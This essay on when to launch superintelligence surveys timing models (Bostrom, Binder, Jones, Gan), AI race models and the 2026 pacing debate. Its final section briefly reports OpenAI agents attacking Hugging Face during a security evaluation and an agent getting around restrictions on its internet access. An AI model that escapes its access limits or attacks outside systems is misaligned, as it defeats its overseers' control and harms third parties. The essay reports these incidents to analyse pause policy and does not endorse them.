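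*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier timing model, reached a more cautious result. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept larger risks. Bostrom's thresholds for acceptable risk are far higher, partly because he counts only people now alive.

If the pessimists are right about the risk, Bostrom's model supports their conclusion rather than refuting it. With an initial risk of 99% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice under the model is to wait 35.5 years, and if the risk never falls, it is never to launch. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than a younger person does, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

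The rate of safety progress is as uncertain as the risk itself. The two are probably linked, because the harder a superintelligence is to control, the higher the risk and the more slowly research will reduce it. An analyst who assumes high risk with rapid progress, or low risk with slow progress, should explain why. A government could learn something about the rate before anyone builds a superintelligence by asking safety researchers to predict which failures they will be able to prevent in the next generation of AI systems, then checking how many of those they prevent.

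## Adding future generations and the uncertain value of waiting

Bostrom's surgery comparison counts only people alive today. Adding future generations makes extinction a far greater loss and can turn an argument for speed into one for a very long wait. Bostrom made the best-known argument of that kind more than 20 years before his paper on timing.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If a new population replaced them every century, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for each second that settlement is delayed. If computers built around the stars simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

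These numbers look like an overwhelming argument for speed. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only the beginning of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of it, which is the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. He therefore concluded that cutting the risk by one point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that a utilitarian's practical rule should be "Minimize existential risk!" (Existential risk includes extinction and anything else that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.)

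On the same assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about one part in a billion. If only the living count and AI would end all deaths, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, over seven million times as much.

### Why Bostrom's emphasis changed

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considered people who cared only about those then alive. If nobody then alive could live to see the settled galaxies, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction. Bostrom called that a large disaster of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without outranking everything else. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive long enough to benefit, perhaps because scientists learned to stop ageing. Those people could gain a great deal from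 fast progress, so someone who cared only about people then alive would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that they would die of old age first.

Bostrom's 2026 models quantify that balance. He has not withdrawn his 2003 argument that a utilitarian should put reducing extinction risk first, and in a note he repeats that very long delays can be best from the impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk. The emphasis differs because the 2026 paper considers what is good for people now alive. It is therefore a mistake to cite either paper against the other.

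### Whether possible people should count

The person-affecting view fits a common belief about having children. Most people think parents must look after the children they have, but few think a couple wrongs anyone by having none. The view also protects the living from extreme demands. About 62 million people die each year, and it seems harsh to deny them a possible cure in order to cut risk by one in a billion, mainly for the benefit of people who do not exist. Adding up the wellbeing of everyone who might live also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one, an awkward result that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

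But the strict version of the view ignores some victims who seem to matter. A government might save money by burying radioactive waste carelessly, and the waste might kill thousands of people 300 years later. The decision would also change where people worked and whom they met, and therefore which children were born. After 300 years, the whole population would consist of people who would never have existed if the government had been careful. If the victims' lives were worth living until the waste killed them, the decision made none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that almost any action with large effects on the future changes who is born, so on this view its effects on later people provide no general moral reason for or against it.

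Defenders can reply that burying the waste carelessly violates the victims' rights even though it does not make them worse off. That may explain the waste case, but it doesn't help with extinction, which leaves no future victims whose rights anyone could violate. If everyone alive agreed to be the last generation and no one suffered for it, then on the strict view there would be nothing to regret on behalf of those who never lived. Some philosophers accept this, but it is hard to believe that the end of humanity would be no worse than the deaths of the people alive when it happened.

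There is also room between counting possible people fully and ignoring them. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 10 billion people alive at a time and lives of 100 years. That makes a trillion future people, without settling a single star. Let *w* be the weight given to each of them, where 1 is the weight of a living person. If AI would end all deaths and the risk is fairly low, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than about

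$$\frac{62\text{ million}}{8.3\text{ billion}+w\times 1\text{ trillion}}$$

When *w* is zero, this is 0.75 percentage points, as before. It falls to 0.34 points if a future life counts for one-hundredth of a present one, and to 0.006 points if it counts equally. Even a small weight therefore makes a large difference, but someone who gives future people 1% of the weight still has to ask whether a year of work would reduce the risk by a third of a point.

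### How long the future might be

The largest estimates of lives saved depend on humanity surviving for a very long time after the present danger. As Harris (2023) describes in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction in later centuries makes the future shorter, and so makes surviving this century less valuable.

If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more complete centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises the average to five. If the chance is 50%, removing this century's risk raises the average from one century to two. The gain is one century in both cases. Someone who expects the danger to stay high forever therefore has less reason to consider reducing it astronomically valuable than the numbers in *Astronomical Waste* imply.

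Bostrom's conclusion depends on the danger falling sharply later on. Supporters of this idea say we live in a "time of perils", in which people can already destroy themselves but have not yet learned how to prevent it. Even if they learn, natural disasters will remain, though the risk from those seems tiny. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, based on the survival of other mammals and the record of large disasters.

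The table shows how much delay a one-point cut in the present risk would be worth, assuming that each future year is equally valuable.

| Extinction risk after the present danger | Average length of the future | Delay worth accepting for a one-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a century | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% a century | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 870,000 years | 8,700 years |
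| None for a billion years | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

The delay in the last row is two million times as long as the delay in the first. A growing population would raise the figures, because more people would be alive in later years. Nobody knows what the risk will be in the year 3000, so anyone who uses the last row should explain why it will be so low. But even the first row justifies some waiting, and a long future doesn't have to be certain to affect the decision. Someone who gives the third row a 10% chance and the first row 90% should accept a delay of several hundred years, because the third row accounts for most of the average.

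Superintelligence might end the time of perils, for example by helping governments stop engineered pandemics and avoid wars. So even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival has a reason not to wait forever.

### Waiting while other dangers continue

Damon Binder's 2021 timing model weighs this reason against the benefits of more safety research. As Bostrom summarises it, the model balances the background risk that builds up while people wait against the one-off risk of the launch, to maximise the chance that humanity survives both.

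Suppose that other dangers give humanity a yearly extinction hazard of *δ* and that a launch after *t* years has a catastrophe probability of *p*. The chance of surviving both is

$$e^{-\delta t}(1-p)$$

People should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard. They should launch when the two are equal. If safety research lowers *p* at a steady rate *r*, that happens when

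$$p=\frac{\delta}{\delta+r}$$

This is almost the same formula as in Bostrom's later paper, but it uses the chance that humanity goes extinct instead of the chance that a person dies, which changes the answer hugely. The table assumes a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year.

| What can go wrong while people wait | Yearly chance | Catastrophe probability at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual dies (Bostrom's model) | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
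| Humanity goes extinct | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Humanity goes extinct | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity goes extinct from natural causes | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 93 years |

At the current rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait, and Binder's rule gives those deaths no weight. This is reasonable only if the long future is so valuable that everything before it is negligible. Someone who cares about both those deaths and the long future should expect an answer between the first row and the others.

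The answer also depends on who is deciding. A government that feared for its own survival might use a hazard of 1% a year in its calculation when the hazard for humanity was 0.1%. If safety researchers then cut the risk from launching from 12% to 8%, the government would have a reason to launch, although humanity should still wait.

### Growth in exchange for extinction risk

The economist Charles Jones looks at a different benefit, higher consumption. He presented his model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version, people choose how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. When they switch it off, the growth and the risk stop. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the choice.

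He infers from what Americans will pay for safety that they value a year of life at about $250,000. That is roughly six times their yearly consumption of about $40,000. The 1% risk from running the AI for another year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10%, so running it is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

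How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. A risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3 means the benefit shrinks faster.

| How the benefit of consumption diminishes | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
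| Risk aversion of 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that he was surprised to find people with log preferences "willing to take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone". But if the AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, another year of running it brings a benefit worth 10% of consumption and a risk equivalent to losing 12%, so nobody in the table, including people with log preferences, should switch it on. A later paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), likewise finds in its model that a planner with a risk aversion above 1 should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

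With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite consumption has limited value. In Jones's units, an average American year is now worth 6, and with a risk aversion of 2 no amount of money could raise that above 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Doubling everyone's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50%, even if people got no richer. Longer lives raise the tolerated risk so much because they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk. Both concern years of life, and a person's second 40 years need not be worth less than the first in the way that a second car is.

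Jones's model already includes future generations, since it assumes a constant population forever. Their number doesn't change his answer, because they share both the higher consumption and the risk. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, future people lose almost nothing from caution, since they get the same benefits a little later. The answers differ because Jones's simple model assumes that people who turn down the risk give up the extra growth permanently. The one-in-three figure therefore depends on the assumption that waiting achieves nothing. If ordinary growth of 2% a year continued, consumption would still reach 55 times today's level after about 200 years, and a safer AI might bring it sooner. Tom Houlden has extended the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause.

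### When faster progress might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that halting technological development can be risky. If people already have dangerous technology, they face some risk every year that they keep it without developing better defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk and distinguish it from transition risk, which comes from the experiments people run to develop new technology.

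Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technology that carries a 0.1% risk of extinction a year. The total risk is 4.9% if it takes 50 years to get through and 2.5% if it takes 25. If the risk never falls, extinction is eventually certain however fast humanity moves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the danger of standing still with a world that keeps returning to 1924. Each return might lower the immediate risk, but people would have to survive the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again and again.

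Growth can also make people safer by making them richer. As in Jones's model, people who already consume a lot have more reason to spend on staying alive. Risk may therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of this argument, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model withstands his criticism. The later model still relies on governments choosing sensible policies as their citizens get richer.

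The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the experiments, because doing a risky experiment ten years earlier does not make it safer. The newer version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger increases more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, as it might if researchers had less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may well be high.

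This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but a poor one for building superintelligence as fast as possible, because the main result concerns speeding up all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could reduce risk more than changing the pace of everything. Speeding up AI without also speeding up safety research could raise the total risk.

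### Gan's model of an unknown

Most of these models assume the analyst knows how quickly waiting makes AI safer. In the November preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate.

Gan models a stretch of AI development that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental work. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Catastrophe here means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, and it can happen in two ways. State hazard is the danger of operating the current model, which adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. The monthly hazard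 is

$$\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here *F* is the capability of the best model and *Ḟ* is how fast it rises. The first term is the state hazard and the second is the step hazard. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of every later model.

Slowing down without learning anything is harmful in this model because the company operates dangerous systems for longer and still has to take every step. In one of Gan's examples, a rule cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of computing power. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

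The regulator wants two limits to hold however productive safety research turns out to be. The monthly hazard can be no more than about 1.6% for each of three companies, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents a rival's ability to catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the company has at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes at least 17.2 months, even if they use all the computing power for this. If productivity is less than 57% of what Gan assumes, they need more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month limit.

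Gan proposes that the company first spend 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, without advancing its models. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have needed half the company's computing power a year earlier now needs only an eighth, and the company can use the rest to continue its safety research. Under this plan, customers get nothing until month 30.

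| Policy | Productivity of safety research (1 = assumed value) | Probability of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | 0% |
| Learn for 12 months, then use all spare computing for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide spare computing between safety and customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The second row gives Gan's headline result. A productivity of 0.69 is the lowest at which that policy meets both promises. The 13% loss is small partly because customers get full service again for the second half of the five years, though they lose everything over the first two. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the loss rises to 43% of the five-year value.

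The shorter policy causes a smaller loss because it relies on better knowledge. A regulator who could show that productivity was at least as high as the assumed value could reduce the loss from 13% to 4.1%. Evidence about safety research would therefore benefit the companies' customers as well as everyone in danger.

Gan also tests whether it would be better to pause later, as Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" suggests. In the basic scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, followed by the usual safety effort, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later date does better. Pausing later helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. The best date is then month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%, so the date of the pause matters much less in that case than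 whether there is one.

Gan says plainly that these inputs are judgments, not measurements. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan derives the productivity figure from the same example, in which strict regulation lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of ordinary safety work would have to cut all later danger by 8.3% to produce the fall. Because the assumption that a pause works comes from the example, the model's results are not evidence for it. The model can show what follows if the assumption is right, and how much less productive than assumed safety research could be before the promises fail.

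The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, and that companies obey the rules. Even if they do, the ceiling allows far more risk than the 8% in Gan's scenario. If all three companies stayed exactly at their limits for 30 months, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 77%. The scenario's risk is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

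### What a month of safety work achieves

All the arguments for waiting depend on how much risk a month of safety work removes, which nobody has measured. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its users or breaks its rules, both before and after trying to fix the problem. But it is hard to infer the chance of a catastrophe from those counts, because a method that halves ordinary failures might do nothing to prevent a rare and disastrous one.

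Researchers could more easily test whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. They could apply a method developed on one generation of models to the next, without changing it, and record what share of failures it still prevents. Early work would be more worthwhile if that share stayed high over several generations, while a sharp drop each time would support waiting until researchers had the more advanced system to study.

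Measuring the work also requires accounting for what the researchers would have done anyway. Suppose a company already plans to test a new system for six months before launching it. A law requiring a six-month pause adds neither safety nor delay if the company meets it with those same tests. A pause can also add delay with little extra safety, depending on what the company does with the computing power the pause frees. On Gan's assumptions, a 12-month pause would cut later danger by 89% if the company moved its research computing to safety, by 64% if it kept its usual safety effort, and by only 40% if it used everything to serve customers.

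Whether counting future people changes the case for waiting can depend on how much of the fall in risk the pause causes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% today and would be 16% after a one-year pause. For someone who counts only the living and thinks AI would end all deaths, waiting is worthwhile at this level of risk if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.6 points. If the pause causes the whole four-point fall, it easily meets that threshold. But if researchers would have achieved nine-tenths of the fall before launch without a pause, the pause reduces the risk by only 0.4 points. That is too little for this person but enough for someone who gives each of a trillion future people one-hundredth of the weight of a living person.

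## Testing whether racing would bring the projected benefit

The timing models treat the launch of superintelligence as a single decision, but several companies in at least two countries are trying to build it, and each controls only its own pace. A company or country that is racing develops AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of its rivals. People defend racing with two arguments, often together.

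The early-arrival argument is that AI will save lives, so the sooner it comes the better. If that is true, it doesn't matter who builds the AI. Someone who believed only this would welcome a rival's progress and share chips and research results with them, because that would bring cures sooner.

The worse-actor argument is that if we hold back, somebody more reckless or tyrannical will get there first. That is a reason to arrive before the rival, but not to arrive soon. A ten-year delay on both sides would be consistent with the argument, as long as they finished in the same order. The argument also supports slowing the rival down, for instance by refusing to sell it chips or guarding research against spies.

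The two arguments can lead to opposite advice. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of a Chinese one. Someone worried only about the Chinese company can accept the American one spending most of those eight months on safety tests, but someone worried about deaths from delay will object to every month. A politician who wants both maximum speed and a ban on selling chips to China can't defend the ban by citing the deaths that AI will prevent.

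### What one developer can claim

A developer that uses the early-arrival argument to justify racing has to show how much earlier AI will arrive because it races. If its rivals would produce the same AI a month later without it, the developer can claim at most the lives saved by having AI a month earlier, not all the lives AI would ever save. On the estimates used earlier, a month's benefit is 5.1 million lives if AI would end all deaths, and 770,000 on the middle estimate.

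A company that is not in the lead may not be able to claim any of the projected lives saved, because the technology might arrive on the same date without it. If the company withdrew, its researchers and chips might also move to its rivals, which would shorten any delay.

The company is also responsible for any risk it adds. As before, if AI would end all deaths, racing to get it a month sooner would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents if it raised the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points. On the middle estimate of AI's benefits, the limit is about 0.009 percentage points, or one in 11,000.

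The calculation should also include how rivals may respond to the company's racing. In the table, the company adds 0.02 points of risk by shortening its safety tests, and its rivals add another 0.06 if they shorten theirs to keep up. All the risk figures are invented. The first three rows assume that AI would end all deaths.

| What happens | AI arrives earlier by | Lives saved by earlier arrival | Expected deaths from added risk | Net lives saved |
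|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company races and rivals carry on as before | 1 month | 5.1 million | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |
| Rivals cut safety to keep up | 1 month | 5.1 million | 6.6 million | −1.5 million |
| Rivals cut safety and also bring AI forward by another month | 2 months | 10.2 million | 6.6 million | 3.6 million |
| The same, on the middle estimate of AI's benefits | 2 months | 1.5 million | 6.6 million | −5.1 million |

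Rivals' responses can count in the company's favour, as the third row shows, so counting only their cuts to safety would be unfair. A company may also subtract any risk it removes, for example by publishing safety methods that rivals adopt, but it would have to show that it couldn't have developed those methods while moving more slowly.

Nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe to a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company can't use this method to show that its racing saves lives. It is easier to judge whether racing is likely to stay within the limit. If the risk would otherwise be 10%, racing must raise it by less than about one part in 180, which seems unlikely if racing takes much time away from safety work.

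### When it matters who arrives first

The worse-actor argument can justify far more risk than a month's earlier arrival. Suppose a careful developer has a 40% chance of arriving first at its normal pace and a 60% chance if it races. Its AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and its rival's AI would have a 20% chance. At the normal pace the overall risk is

$$0.4\times 10\% + 0.6\times 20\% = 16\%$$

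Racing lowers it to 14%. A change of two percentage points in risk amounts to about 166 million expected lives, over 30 times as many as arriving a month earlier could save.

That result assumes that racing makes neither developer less careful. If racing raises the careful developer's risk to 15% and the rival's to 22%, the overall risk is 17.8%, which is worse than not racing. If the rival also speeds up enough to restore the original odds of finishing first, the risk is 19.2%. Developers on both sides tend to think of themselves as the careful ones, so a developer that wants to justify racing has to show that it really is much safer than its rival, that racing improves its chances of finishing first even after the rival responds, and that it will still be much safer after racing.

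*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some people treat misalignment, the danger that an AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend, as an argument for racing. This makes sense only if the winning side is better at preventing misalignment. If neither side knows how to control a superintelligence, which country builds it makes little difference to whether it kills people. People may fear a rival's victory for other reasons, such as a permanent dictatorship enforced by an AI that works as intended, but a count of lives saved would miss most of that harm.

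The rival may also turn out not to be a threat. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bombs, began as a race with Germany. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then their leaders had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan. Those reasons may have been good, but they needed a separate justification. A government that races because of a rival should therefore say in advance what would end the race, such as evidence that the rival is years behind.

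### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the basic model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

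A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With no enmity, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, while with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the two best teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can draw level by choosing *s* − Δ, and by going a fraction lower it wins. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower prefers to win if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The highest safety level that the leader can afford is therefore

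$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.5. With an enmity of 1, it is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. The worse-actor argument can therefore be self-defeating. If each side comes to believe that the other's victory would be a disaster, both become willing to take much larger risks.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when the teams' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the third column, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own.

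| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if abilities are unknown | Chance of disaster if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. More information does too, which *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to give up most of its safety precautions, while a team with no information keeps a moderate level of precaution.

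These teams choose a safety level once and can't negotiate, watch one another or change their minds, so the percentages can't be used to predict a real race. Some evidence suggests that people respond to competition in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who had fallen behind in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. But the players weren't risking their lives, so executives might be more careful.

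### What the 2026 models add

A firm may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, even if it would prefer that nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how this can happen when firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe costs it 200. If the firm stays out, its rivals have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects to lose 60. If it joins, the risk rises to 32%, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so it expects to lose about 50. Joining is therefore better for the firm, although all the firms would be better off if none of them raced.

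In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this happens once the number of firms passes a critical threshold. Below it, giving each firm more resources can make AI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. They also find that if one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. That is the opposite of the response in the calculation above, and it means a company's restraint can remove more risk than its own work would have caused.

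*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. In an illustrative scenario also used in Gan's model of safety ceilings, three racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the companies' joint interests would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would leave a risk of 53.6%.

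The common rule would delay AI by 51 months. Even if AI would end all deaths, that delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk by more than about 3 percentage points, and in Gan's scenario it cuts the risk by 71. Someone who thinks the risk is only 2% would still reject the rule, because the delay could cut the risk by at most 2 points. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that competition is why real companies move so fast.

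*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no risk until the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of that research. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, it is not stable for both to race forever, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between those levels, each firm races or holds back depending on which it expects the other to do.

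In one of their examples from this middle range, two evenly matched firms would each earn about 16% more by slowing down together than by racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down alone until its rival catches up, it earns 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. A company may therefore be right that it would earn less by slowing down alone, and still have good reason to want an agreement that both slow down.

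Firms in the middle range can keep to a slower pace if each knows that the other will start racing when it sees someone cheat. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, and the longer a cheating company can hide its models, the bigger the lead it can build. Fudenberg and Koh therefore conclude that openness about capabilities makes restraint easier, whereas in the 2013 model it makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in the older model can respond to what they learn only by cutting safety. Openness is useful when companies have agreed to slow down or can punish those that don't, but otherwise a nervous leader may only learn how close its rival is.

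A country with a large enough lead may be able to slow down alone. In the two-country model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a frontrunner that fears catastrophe and is likely to win chooses to pause, even while the other country keeps racing. When the two are nearly level, the frontrunner may fear being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe.

### How a pause could backfire

In Bostrom's models, a pause is often the best choice, but he lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Development might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. If the rules exempted national security, it might move into the military, where there is less public oversight. Countries that signed an international ban might cheat or accuse one another of cheating.

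A pause might also come at the wrong time. If it came too early, people could decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance in a sudden and dangerous jump once it ended. A pause meant to be short might become permanent, and people would never get the benefits of AI. Bostrom also worries about rules that create paperwork without reducing danger, and about a government that becomes more totalitarian to enforce a ban.

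These are reasonable fears, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. No single pause could go wrong in all 14 ways. For example, loose enforcement would let work continue elsewhere, while strict enforcement would risk too much state control. Racing too can strengthen the military's role and increase hostility between countries, so an opponent of pausing has to compare these harms under both policies.

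How long a pause could last, and what risks it would carry, depend on who pauses. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because it needs no new bureaucracy and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only "a small number of months". A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bad rules and military exemptions. An international prohibition with inspections could close the military loophole, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. As a more limited option, he suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

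A country may be able to pause for longer than a company can without losing its lead. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. The group also estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing, presumably because the rival advances more slowly. If that is right, a company that paused alone for six months could lose its place to a domestic competitor, but the country could keep its lead if all its companies had to pause for the same six months. These estimates are judgments, and the lead could disappear quickly if a rival stole the leader's models.

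### The 2026 debate about pacing

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He thought this could give them another year or two. Earlier that year, Haggstrom had criticised him for insisting that pushing forward was the only option.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

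Critics warned of a real danger that government intervention could protect the largest companies from competition. But a company can have a selfish reason to want a common rule without wanting to shut out competitors. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the company just wants relief from the pressure to cut safety.

The US government has not agreed to slow down, and in late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount how he cancelled his predecessor's safety reporting rules and later published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". They argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

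On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could reduce risk in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

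### What the companies' pauses show

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and using its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

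These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, even with strong rivals. That counts against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But the companies paused after specific failures, and mostly for weeks. It is much harder to stop for a year because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared, while competitors continue. The pauses also don't show whether rivals would keep an agreement, since each company decided separately.

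OpenAI's two-week pause in training probably delayed AI by much less than two weeks, because the company stopped only part of its work and its rivals carried on. If AI would end all deaths, a full two-week delay would mean 2.4 million deaths that could have been prevented. Nobody has measured how much risk the pause removed.

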